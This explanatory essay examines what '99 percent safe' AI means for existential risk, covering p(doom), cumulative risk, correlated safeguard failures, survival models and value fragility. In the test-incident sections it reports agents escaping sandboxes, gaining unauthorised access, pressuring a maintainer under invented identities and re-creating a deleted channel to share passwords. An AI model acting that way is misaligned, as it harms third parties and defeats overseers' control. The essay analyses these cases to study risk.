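# Does a 99 percent safe AI still pose an existential risk? How to reason about small probabilities of catastrophe

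## What does "99 percent safe" mean?

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its future prospects, for example by taking away its control over its own fate for good. Existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe over a stated period. Philosophers apply both terms to dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and much of the discussion today is about artificial intelligence. Some of the people who build AI think it could cause an existential catastrophe, while others find the idea far-fetched. Both camps cite percentages, but a phrase like "99 percent safe" tells us very little until someone explains what the 99 percent is a percentage of.

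### Kinds of existential catastrophe

Extinction is the simplest kind. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define it strictly as no living human remaining, so a disaster that killed billions would not count if anyone survived. They also describe two other outcomes. In an irreversible collapse, people survive but permanently lose the ability to keep or rebuild a civilisation with a viable future. In permanent disempowerment, people may be numerous and even prosperous, but they have no real influence over civilisation's direction and no realistic way to regain it.

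In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves gives two reasons not to define existential catastrophe simply as extinction. Humanity will die out at some point whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will eventually run down, so the catastrophe has to be dying out early. And some futures with plenty of survivors look about as bad as extinction, such as one where a remnant lives at subsistence level after a nuclear war or pandemic and never recovers advanced technology, or one where a totalitarian regime rules the whole world forever. Including permanence in the definition creates another problem, because someone who watched such a regime take power could not know that it would last, and so could not be certain that an existential catastrophe had happened.

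Whether a catastrophe is existential depends on whether humanity could recover, not just on how many people die. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "catastrophic" for harm that reaches about a tenth of the world's population but leaves room for recovery. It cites the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, as a historical example. A dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would count as existential even if it killed far fewer people.

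### Counting and believing

Some percentages come from the rules of a game or from counting. The odds of winning any prize in Britain's National Lottery are about 1 in 4.9. Road crashes kill more than a million of the world's eight billion or so people each year, or very roughly 0.01 percent. HuffPost's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη θα μας αφανίσει;* ("Will Artificial Intelligence Wipe Us Out?") uses both as examples of calculable risks.

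The probability of an existential catastrophe can't be measured by counting past cases, because none has happened, and some would leave nobody to count them. A percentage for one is therefore a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability, rather than a measured frequency. The number alone doesn't show whether the credence rests on good reasons. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise this problem in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026). If they announced an 80 percent chance that aliens will land within ten years, they write, people would ask to see the evidence. They accept the use of numbers in forecasting generally, but object that the numbers for AI and extinction come from no validated model or method.

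People informally call such a credence p(doom), short for "probability of doom". It is a person's own probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and people often give it without specifying a time period or defining doom. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, recently put his between 10 and 20 percent. He also told CNN that people who offer such estimates are "just giving you their gut feeling" (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*).

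People argue so much about small credences because of expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a shipowner has a 1 percent chance of losing a cargo worth $1 million, the expected loss is 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,000. An owner who cares only about expected value would pay up to that much to guarantee safe passage. For a cargo worth $1 billion, the expected loss is $10 million. If humanity is what might be lost, even a 1 percent chance seems enormous, though people dispute whether the multiplication still makes sense at that scale.

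### Five readings

Someone who calls an AI "99 percent safe" could have at least five different things in mind.

| Reading | Unit | What the other 1 percent is | What must be added before an existential risk follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 99 percent credence that AI never causes an existential catastrophe | The whole future, taken once | An existential catastrophe | Nothing |
| 99 percent of actions are harmless | One action | An action that does some harm, of any size | Harm that spreads across the world, that nobody stops and from which humanity never recovers |
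| 99 percent of systems are safe | One system | An unsafe system | Enough ability and access to do worldwide damage, and the failure of everything that might contain it |
| 99 percent safe per year | One year | A year with a serious failure | A route from that failure to an existential catastrophe, and a number of years |
| Goals match human values to 99 percent | No agreed unit | Something people value that the AI neglects or gets wrong | Power to act without correction, and a gap that humanity cannot live with |

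Only the credence in the top row gives a 1 percent existential risk without further calculation, though that credence may or may not be well founded. The other four rows could be consistent with a risk of practically zero or one far above 1 percent.

A customer-service assistant that handles a million requests a day and gets 1 percent of them harmfully wrong gives 10,000 harmful answers a day. That is an appalling record, but it threatens nobody's survival if the worst the assistant can do is send a refund to the wrong account. The same rate of harmful actions would be unacceptable in a system that controls a power grid or designs viruses for vaccine research. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a single consequential action could matter even without prolonged operation or sophisticated planning. The average can also hide where the harm falls, because a system might behave well 99 percent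 of the time only because 99 percent of its tasks give it no chance to do anything terrible.

Several steps separate a harmful action from an existential catastrophe. On the typical route that Sienicki and Sienicki describe, the action has real effects in the world, the effects spread, attempts to stop them fail, the damage reaches the scale of civilisation, and then survival or recovery fails. Each step needs its own argument, because evidence for one is not evidence for the next. Sceptics use these steps in their arguments. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* describes several checkpoints along any path from a rogue AI to extinction, which would give people warning that a hypothetical danger was becoming a pressing one.

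Sienicki and Sienicki also put the accounting into symbols. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI brings about, E an existential one, and Q the chance of avoiding E once C has happened. Then:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

If P(C) is 1 percent and humanity would have a 90 percent chance of recovering, the first term is 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent, a tenth of P(C). The second term, which is easy to forget, raises the total. It covers outcomes that occur without any disaster, such as people gradually handing decisions to machines, with each handover looking reasonable, until they can't take any of them back. Every individual action in that process could be harmless, so even a perfect safety score per action would not rule out this outcome.

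The claim that 99 percent of AI systems are safe can mean two things. It may mean that one in every hundred systems is actually unsafe, in which case a world with 5,000 systems contains about 50 unsafe ones. Or it may mean that each system has a 1 percent chance of being unsafe, and then it matters a great deal how similar the systems are. A company can run a million copies of one model. Because copies share their flaws, there is roughly a 99 percent chance that all of them are safe and a 1 percent chance that none are. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise worry that essential institutions that depend on shared models may fail together. However, an unsafe system is only as dangerous as its abilities and access allow, and the safe systems around it may help people catch it.

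Yearly figures are common in the study of disasters. Freitas Groff (2023), who gathered benchmarks for judging AI risk in *AI Reference Classes*, considers many risks, such as extinction by asteroid, to be properly yearly. If the bad event in "99 percent safe per year" is a serious accident, there is an existential risk only if further steps could lead from the accident to permanent ruin. If the bad event is an existential catastrophe, the phrase is much worse than it sounds, because a constant 1 percent risk each year makes a catastrophe more likely than not within seventy years.

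A 99 percent match of goals is a degree of similarity, not a probability. Grey and Segerie use "misalignment" for AI systems pursuing goals different from what humans intended, and there is no accepted scale for how different those goals are. The same 99 percent could describe a minor loss or a catastrophe, depending on what is missing. Suppose an AI faithfully serves ninety-nine of a hundred things people care about. If the missing one is humor, people could live with the loss. If it is people's freedom to change their minds about what the AI should do, and the AI is powerful enough to have its way, permanent disempowerment could be close to certain.

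### How one number comes to mean different things

Even if everyone agrees to talk only about credences in an existential catastrophe, people can quote the same percentage and disagree without noticing. This happens when they leave out the period it covers, their definition of doom, or a condition it depends on.

The time period attached to a probability is easy to misreport. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, set off a public dispute by writing on X that AI could kill all humans and that he put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), an article that warns readers about such numbers, quoted him correctly but a few lines later restated his estimate as a greater than 10 percent chance "by 2030". Hubinger's decade runs to 2036. If 10 percent were spread evenly over it, only about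 4 percent would fall before the end of 2030, so the restatement more than doubled the claim.

Forecasts that do include dates show how much the dates matter. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports on a project in which AI systems make the forecasts. They put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050, a ceiling ten times higher. A billion deaths would still not be an existential catastrophe unless the loss were permanent in the relevant sense. According to Harford, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's rule for honest forecasting is to tie the forecast to something objective, set a deadline and wait. Harford concedes that waiting is an unsatisfactory test when the forecast is everyone's death. Even then, forecasters can still specify an objective event and a deadline.

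*Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) lists some of the things "p(doom)" can mean: the probability that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, that we die shortly after the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can), or that we die shortly after the arrival of superintelligence, which would far surpass us. King adds that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses it for the probability that AI ever kills us. One reader of the essay replied that a person can sensibly give a high figure for 2100 and a low one for 2030 if they believe that today's language models won't lead to AGI and that AGI will be hard to control when it comes.

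One person's probability of doom can vary widely with the definition of doom. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* sets out the estimates of Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment. He gave 22 percent to an AI takeover, 20 percent to most humans dying within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and 46 percent to humanity somehow irreversibly messing up its future within the same ten years. Of the 20 percent, 11 points came from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars. He could truthfully have given any of the three figures as his p(doom), and none of them is a probability of extinction. The ten years start whenever someone builds the AI, rather than on a fixed date.

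Other writers define existential risk differently. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses "x-risk", the usual abbreviation of existential risk, to mean only extinction by AI. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a small online poll, about 80 percent of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. A self-selected sample this small shows little about wider opinion, but it does show that people who discuss the subject disagree. If humans kept the solar system and AI took every other star, some people would call that a good outcome, while others would call it an existential catastrophe because humanity would have lost nearly all of its potential.

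The condition people most often leave out is "if someone builds superintelligence". Suppose Anna and Ben both say "1 percent by 2040". Both think superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of arriving by then, and that only superintelligence could cause the catastrophe. Anna means 1 percent if it arrives, so her overall risk is 0.2 × 1 percent, or 0.2 percent. Ben means 1 percent overall, so he must think that superintelligence, once built, has a 5 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Their estimates differ by a factor of five, although they believe they agree. The same confusion happens with large probabilities. In *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one participant objects to asking for p(doom) conditional on someone building superintelligence soon with present techniques. He expects people to quote the answer as if it were an unconditional forecast.

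A p(doom) also doesn't specify what people will do to reduce the danger. A commenter on King's essay complained that people treat the figure like a constant of physics, when strict worldwide regulation might lower it a lot. Christiano, for example, gave a 15 percent chance of a takeover by AI systems that humans build, but said it would be more like 50 percent if nobody tried to avoid one. His lower figure already assumes a good deal of safety work, some of which people have yet to do.

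## When does a 1 percent failure rate add up to a catastrophe?

A small risk becomes a large one if people run it often enough. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of an existential catastrophe every year. Humanity's chance of getting through one year is 99 percent, its chance of getting through two is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 percent, and each further year multiplies the figure by 0.99 again. Cumulative risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe over the whole period, is what remains. If p is the risk per year and n is the number of years:

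cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

At 1 percent a year, the cumulative risk is about 10 percent over 10 years, 63 percent over 100 and 99.996 percent over 1,000. Adding up the yearly risks would give 100 percent for the century, which is too high because it counts the risk in later years even if humanity has already been destroyed. By the same formula, keeping the risk for a whole century to 1 percent requires a yearly risk of about 0.01 percent.

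The unit can also be an action or a system, but p has to be the chance of catastrophe, not of any failure. For the customer-service assistant that can do nothing worse than misdirect a refund, p is zero, however many requests it handles. Now suppose a system that also takes 10,000 harmful actions a day has access to something far more dangerous, and one in a billion of those actions causes an existential catastrophe. The system takes 3.65 million harmful actions a year, so the risk is about 0.4 percent a year and about 31 percent over a century. Much of the disagreement about small failure rates is about what fraction of harmful actions would cause a catastrophe. Nobody has measured that fraction, and it may be zero for most systems.

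### When the risk isn't constant

The formula holds only if the risk is the same every year and the years are independent, meaning that a safe year doesn't make the next one any safer or more dangerous. Neither condition is likely to hold for AI.

If the annual risk starts at 1 percent and falls by a tenth each year, perhaps because safety research makes progress, the cumulative risk never passes about 9.5 percent. But the annual risk has to fall fast enough. If it is 1 percent in the first year, half a percent in the second, a third of a percent in the third and so on, the cumulative risk is only about 5 percent after a century but eventually approaches 100 percent.

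Some people expect nearly all the danger to come once, during the transition to AI that is much more capable than humans. If that transition carries a 1 percent risk and everything is safe afterwards, the total risk is 1 percent. If there are ten such transitions, each bringing a more powerful generation of AI and a new 1 percent risk, the total is nearly 10 percent.

The years also stop being independent when people don't know what the yearly risk is. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 2 percent a year or zero. The average is still 1 percent, but the chance of a catastrophe over a century is about 43 percent instead of 63, because in half the cases there is no risk at all. Each safe year is some evidence that the risk is zero, and a hundred of them would raise the probability of that from 50 percent to about 88.

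### Safeguards in layers

Risk grows with repetition, but layers of protection reduce it. Suppose a dangerous action leads to disaster only if three safeguards all fail: the AI's training to refuse, a program that monitors it, and a person who has to approve what it does. If each fails 10 percent of the time, and the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

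If there is also a 2 percent chance of some shared cause that defeats all three safeguards at once, the remaining risk is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1 percent, which is about 21 times the risk without it. Better safeguards would hardly help, because nearly all of the risk comes from the shared cause. Even if each one failed only 1 percent of the time, the risk would still be about 2 percent. Failures that tend to happen together because they share a cause are called correlated failures, and engineers worry about them in any system that relies on backups.

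Copies of one AI model are likely to fail from shared causes because they have the same learned parameters. An input that tricks one copy will generally trick the others, and they all have any blind spot left over from training. If a company has one copy do the work, a second watch it and a third check the second one's reports, the protection is closer to that of one safeguard than three.

Failures in different models can also share a cause. In 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had reached the open internet from a supposedly sealed environment and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. OpenAI then reported the same type of breakout. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) explains that the same outside firm, Irregular, was involved in both companies'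 tests, and that in both cases a misconfiguration had left a way out. Anthropic's rate was about 1 in 47,000 runs, but the runs shouldn't be treated as independent, since one setup error can expose many of them at once.

Correlation between systems' failures can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. Suppose 100 systems each have a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. If they are independent, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is dangerous and practically no chance that all of them are. If they are copies with the same flaws, both chances are 1 percent. Copies are therefore safer when one dangerous system is enough to cause a catastrophe, and independent systems are safer when the safe ones can contain a dangerous one.

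### Four ways humanity might survive

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, apply this kind of multiplication to AI risk as a whole. They describe four main ways in which humanity could survive the next few thousand years:

- Technical plateau: AI powerful enough to destroy humanity turns out to be too hard to build.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans research that would lead to such AI.
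- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but destroying humanity would not serve its goals.
- Oversight: some powerful AI does have the goal of destroying humanity, but people reliably detect and disable it.

In their model, humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. "Destroyed" covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and AI so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices.

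The paper estimates the risk by multiplying the chance that the technical plateau fails by the chance that the cultural plateau fails given that the technical one has, and so on through the list. It works through several imaginary people's estimates. Each percentage below, except in the last column, is the chance that a story saves humanity if the ones before it have failed.

| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
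|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist is nine times as confident as the pessimist in each story, but the pessimist's estimate of the chance of destruction is 6,561 times as high. Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is unreasonably confident and that the real chance is significant, at least about 5 percent. Even someone who is 80 percent sure that a plateau will save humanity leaves a 20 percent chance that it won't. To get the total risk below 5 percent, they must also be more than 75 percent sure that alignment or oversight would work in that case.

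They give reasons to doubt each story. Technical progress might not plateau, because AI systems could help to improve AI. Even if it did, millions of roughly human-level systems in charge of the economy and weapons might be dangerous enough without superintelligence. A ban would need agreement among rivals who each gain by carrying on, and would have to last for thousands of years. An accident might prompt a ban, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but no country has banned cars, despite the number of people they kill. Alignment has to hold up while AI and people compete for scarce resources. If some AI did leave humanity alone, companies would go back to building one they could use. Oversight relies on fallible people, rules and switches, so small risks of failure build up over time unless they are perfectly correlated.

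People who try this calculation themselves can easily get the later columns wrong. If alignment has failed, the AI may be hiding its goals and working against its overseers, so oversight should be given a lower chance of success than if the AI were merely unreliable. Anyone who multiplies four separate guesses without making that adjustment will underestimate the risk.

The model may also overstate the risk, because it treats destruction as certain once the four stories have failed. Cappelen and colleagues say other survival stories could be added, though they doubt this would vindicate the strong optimist. Sceptics could argue, for example, that a powerful and hostile AI might try to destroy humanity and fail. If the chance of that were 50 percent, every figure in the last column would halve. The estimates also cover thousands of years, so they aren't comparable with a forecast for 2100.

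### Could safety measures make things worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make a stranger argument in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*. In their example, a rock climber four feet off the ground is certain to fall sooner or later, and she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be wrong to give it to her, because the chalk would help her climb higher without preventing the fall, and a fall that would have broken a few bones might then kill her.

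Their argument about AI has four premises. The first is that there will be a serious failure at some point, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The second is that the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things will be. The third is that safety measures postpone the first failure, so AI is more powerful by the time it happens. The fourth is that people shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse. It follows that people shouldn't make AI safer. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle, because the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is highly implausible, and they want readers to work out which premise to give up. They don't extend the argument to ordinary precautions, since sterilising surgical instruments doesn't make the instruments more dangerous over time.

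A safety measure can raise the expected number of deaths even if it makes failure unlikely. Suppose that, without the measure, AI is sure to fail early and kill 10,000 people. With it, AI has only a 1 percent chance of ever failing, but a failure would kill all eight billion people. The measure prevents 99 percent of failures but raises the expected number of deaths from 10,000 to 80 million. To keep that number at 10,000, it would have to cut the chance of failure to 1 in 800,000.

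Cappelen and colleagues consider the optimists' reply that safety can improve faster than danger grows, so failure isn't inevitable. They answer that every safety measure depends on some fallible person or device, and that near-perfect safety requires fine control, which damage doesn't. Even if AI helped with safety as much as it added to the danger, the balance would fluctuate, and one bad moment could be enough for a catastrophe. These are reasons to expect difficulty, but they don't prove that failure is certain. If the risk falls quickly enough, the total chance of failure stays below 100 percent however long the risk lasts. It is hard to tell whether AI risk will fall that quickly because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, there is no agreed measure of either AI's capabilities or society's capacity to control them.

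Mitigators accept that AI will fail but want to limit the damage, as a net under the climber would. The philosophers reply that mitigation depends on the same fallible people and devices, that harm is usually harder to undo than to cause, and that some harm, such as death, is irreversible. But they concede that some measures both prevent failures and limit the damage. If the rock face had handles that helped the climber hold on and that the climber could also grab during a fall, climbing higher might be a good idea.

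Holists object to judging everything by the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village, a town and a city, and the police can save only the village. They should save it, even though the first attack will then be a bigger one, on the town. Cappelen and colleagues agree about this case, but reply that nobody can be sure the later AI disasters will come regardless, and that a small disaster might lead people to take precautions that prevent a larger one. They accept that this makes the overall effect of safety measures complicated.

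The argument seems weakest here. My invented figures of 10,000 and 80 million deaths compare one early failure with one late one, which assumes that the early failure prevents the late one. If people respond to the early failure by repairing the system and carrying on, they may suffer both. An early failure helps only if they learn enough from it. *AI Survival Stories* suggests using accidents, including near misses, to build support for a ban on dangerous research. A near miss could provide the warning without the 10,000 deaths.

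### Why extinction is hard to bring about

Sceptics can accept that AI will fail often and still doubt that its failures would cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, started from the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out for AI to wipe them out. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an essay for Scientific American, Vermeer (2025) explains that his team ignored whether an AI would try and asked only whether it could succeed.

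The team thought some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads. Disease was a more plausible threat, but a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the species. The team concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. Vermeer adds that an AI would still have to find the communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, but an AI could make the whole planet uninhabitable by secretly arranging the mass production of much stronger greenhouse gases.

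The team did find ways extinction could happen, but none could happen by accident. An AI would need to have extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and keep running without people once society began to collapse. The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. Vermeer grants that people might create an AI with all four, deliberately or not.

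The Noema essay, by four AI researchers, emphasises that AI depends on people to mine metals, make chips, build power plants and lay cables. Until machines can do all of this, an AI that killed everyone would be destroying its own means of support, and a superintelligent one would presumably realise that. Full automation would take a long time, and the major steps towards it are among the checkpoints the essay describes. The researchers do think AI could be involved in millions of deaths, but they consider a flawed, not very intelligent system connected to nuclear weapons a likelier cause than a superintelligence.

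These arguments work well against anyone who simply adds up failures, since a million misdirected refunds don't add up to even a small part of an extinction. They are less conclusive about how small the risk is. If each of Vermeer's four conditions had an independent 10 percent chance of being met, the chance of all four would be 1 in 10,000. But an AI clever enough to take over chemical plants in secret would probably also be good at persuading people and running its own power supply. Because the conditions share a cause, general capability, the chance of all four being met could be much higher than 1 in 10,000.

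The obstacles may also weaken over time. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to the RAND work, Existential Risk Observatory argues that an AI that had taken control could have billions of years to carry out its plans, so a few isolated communities might only delay it. Vermeer's team also deliberately studied only complete extinction, so its findings don't rule out a permanent loss of control in which nobody dies.

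### What happened in 122 test runs

AI failures can be frequent without coming anywhere near causing extinction. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, disclosed that some of its tests had gone wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven AI models working as agents, which carry out many steps on their own. In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure one of the project's maintainers, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

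Ten runs in 122 is about 8 percent, far worse than a 1 percent failure rate, yet none of the ten was a catastrophe. It would be wrong to expect the same rate elsewhere, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that there was no permitted way to finish the task, although agents sometimes went too far even when they had what they needed to solve it properly. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

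The average also combines very different rates for different models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, or about 21 percent of the 43 runs that used it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for one of its 35 runs, and the other five models for none of their 44. The failures were not independent either. Most of the actions were part of a single line of activity by one agent, and later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left behind.

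AISI shut the runs down within an hour of noticing suspicious traffic on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases because it depended on people being vigilant. Experts disagreed about the lesson. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says the agents did what they were asked: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is more worried because similar behaviour has appeared in models from several developers that have every incentive to get rid of it. If he is right, switching developers wouldn't remove the shared cause. Ciaran Martin, who once led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, blames this and other recent incidents on a lack of monitoring, which testers can address.

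### When an adversary looks for the weak point

A system that is 99 percent safe in ordinary use might not be safe at all against a capable enough adversary. Suppose 1 percent of the ways into a system are unguarded. An intruder who picks one at random has a 1 percent chance of getting in. One who makes a hundred random attempts has a 63 percent chance, and one who can work out where the gap is will get in the first time. The intruder could be a person, or an AI pursuing a goal that its overseers would block.

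Agents have already shown some of this persistence. The OpenAI agents involved in a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used one of OpenAI's internal software systems as a message board to exchange passwords and ways of breaking in. OpenAI rebuilt the system and deleted the board, but according to Scientific American, the agents re-created it another way and resumed collaborating.

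However, an adversary that has to experiment can get caught. Suppose each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, and each failed attempt has a 10 percent chance of getting the intruder shut down for good. The intruder then has about a 9 percent chance of ever getting in. If each failed attempt instead has a 50 percent chance of getting the intruder shut down, that drops to about 2 percent. If nobody is watching and the intruder can keep trying, it will eventually get in. A safeguard that blocks 99 percent of attempts can therefore be strong or nearly useless, depending on what happens after a blocked attempt.

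An adversary can plan a route on which every step is possible, so the sceptics also understate the danger when they multiply the probabilities in a long chain of steps as if the steps were separate accidents. But planning can't change how many warheads exist or how widely people are scattered. Vermeer's team had already assumed an AI that was trying to kill everyone, so the fact that it would choose its route carefully doesn't refute their finding that nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Careful planning matters more for the conditions that depend on human defences, such as whether an AI could take control of factories or keep its plans secret. It also matters only if the AI's goals would lead it to work against people, and how far those goals would have to differ from human ones is a separate question.

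## Can an AI with almost the right goals still be catastrophic?

"99 percent safe" could mean that an AI's goals match human values to 99 percent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of superintelligence, argued that the missing 1 percent could still ruin the future. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he imagines a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom, by which he means the desire not to do the same thing over and over. Such a mind might find one superb experience and replay it until the end of time. He also imagines a mind that wants the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend but doesn't care whether it has really done either, so it would spend eternity feeling wonderful about things that never happened.

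Yudkowsky thinks more than one omission would be this bad, though not every one. He has also compared a nearly correct set of goals to a phone number with nine of its ten digits right, which doesn't connect the caller to someone 90 percent similar. These thought experiments assume that an AI can shape the whole future and nobody can stop it. In *Value fragility and AI takeover*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) builds a similar assumption into his definition of fragility, which is that slightly different values lead to importantly different outcomes when something optimises for them to an extreme.

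### A city that forgets to mention water

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formalizes this worry as a theorem. In its model, people care about many attributes of the world and always want more of each, but resources are scarce, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. People can't list everything they care about, so they give the AI a proxy, a goal that covers only some of the attributes. The AI then raises its score on the proxy as far as resources allow. One example is a website that ranks content by advertising revenue and quality of engagement, but not by the diversity of the content or the well-being of the community. Overall value rises at first, then falls as the system sacrifices what the formula leaves out.

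Suppose a city has 30 units of money to divide among hospitals, schools and the water supply. The value to residents is the three amounts multiplied together, so a city that spends nothing on water gets no value, however good its schools are. The city tells an AI to maximise hospital funding times school funding and forgets to mention water. The AI then moves money out of the water supply step by step.

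| Hospitals | Schools | Water | The AI's score | Value to residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 14 | 64 | 896 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 12 | 12 | 6 | 144 | 864 |
| 14 | 14 | 2 | 196 | 392 |
| 15 | 15 | 0 | 225 | 0 |

The AI's score rises at every step. Residents benefit at first, because the city was spending too much on water, but then they lose everything.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that something similar happens with any fixed proxy that leaves out even one attribute, so including 99 out of 100 attributes doesn't prevent it. Their result depends on two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every level of utility u, the set of feasible states worth at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded.) Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough to do serious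 damage. The further it can fall, the worse the outcome, without limit.

Now suppose the city forgot parks instead of water, and the total value to residents is the sum of the square roots of what the city spends on each of the three services. The same change in spending, from the top row of the table to the bottom, then cuts the total from 9.4 to 7.7. This loss of about 18 percent is bad for residents but not catastrophic.

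### Precautions that work in the model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that any gain on the proxy is a real gain if the AI has to leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. In the city, the AI would have to keep spending 14 on water. The other 16 is already split in the best way, 8 and 8, so the AI could neither harm nor help the city. In practice, it is hard to build an AI that avoids side effects on things nobody has listed.

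People could also revise the proxy, or switch the AI off, at regular intervals. This isn't enough by itself, because the AI might do enormous damage before the first check for a tiny gain in its score. The proof therefore assumes that the AI doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. The proxy also has to include whatever people would currently gain most from increasing.

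Combining the two precautions leads to the best possible outcome. At each step, people tell the AI to trade off the thing they most want more of against the thing they least want more of, and to leave everything else alone. In the city, the AI first balances hospitals against water, at 11 each, which raises the value from 896 to 968. It then balances schools against hospitals, at 9.5 each, which raises the value to about 993. With further rounds, the value approaches 1,000. This works only if the AI lets people change its goal.

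### Why a small error might stay small

The theorem assumes that the AI pushes its score as high as it can, but supporters of mild optimisation argue that it doesn't have to. The result then depends on where the AI stops. In the city example, residents would get the full 1,000 if the AI stopped at a score of 100, but only 392 if it stopped at 196. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a general result called Goldilocks' Law. Under a fairly weak assumption, however little people tell an AI about what they want, some goal and some limited amount of optimisation will leave them better off than an untrained AI would. The proof shows that a suitable amount exists, but not how to find it. The paper adds that holding an AI back also limits the good it can do.

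Critics can also argue that an AI's goals might include every human value but get the weights slightly wrong. Suppose the city's AI should weight the three services equally, but gives hospitals 34 percent and the others 33 percent each. If it maximises a weighted sum of the amounts, it spends all 30 units on hospitals, because a unit there always scores slightly more, and residents get nothing. If it maximises a weighted product, with the weights as exponents, extra spending on any one service brings diminishing returns, so it spends 10.2 units on hospitals and 9.9 on each of the others. Residents then get 999.7 out of a possible 1,000.

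*On the fragility of values*, an online essay, similarly argues that an AI that maximised human values plus something else could still produce a good world. On this view, values are fairly robust once fully defined, but their definition is fragile. A commenter adds that nobody is trying to maximise carbon dioxide, yet the modern world produces plenty of it. An AI might likewise produce a value missing from its goals as a by-product. If so, values don't always compete for resources in the way the theorem assumes.

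But diminishing returns in people's own values don't protect them when the AI's goal omits something they value. In the city, the more the AI has already spent on schools, the less residents gain from each extra dollar it moves there from water. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use such diminishing returns to show when their theorem applies.

A small error in the weight given to a means to an end can also do great damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent whose reward is correct in every situation except one, where it gets a twentieth of the reward for reaching the end just by keeping the means. Reaching the end brings more reward but is followed by a very long wait, so the agent does better on average by keeping the means forever. It is like a person who comes to enjoy having money a little for its own sake and ends up never spending any.

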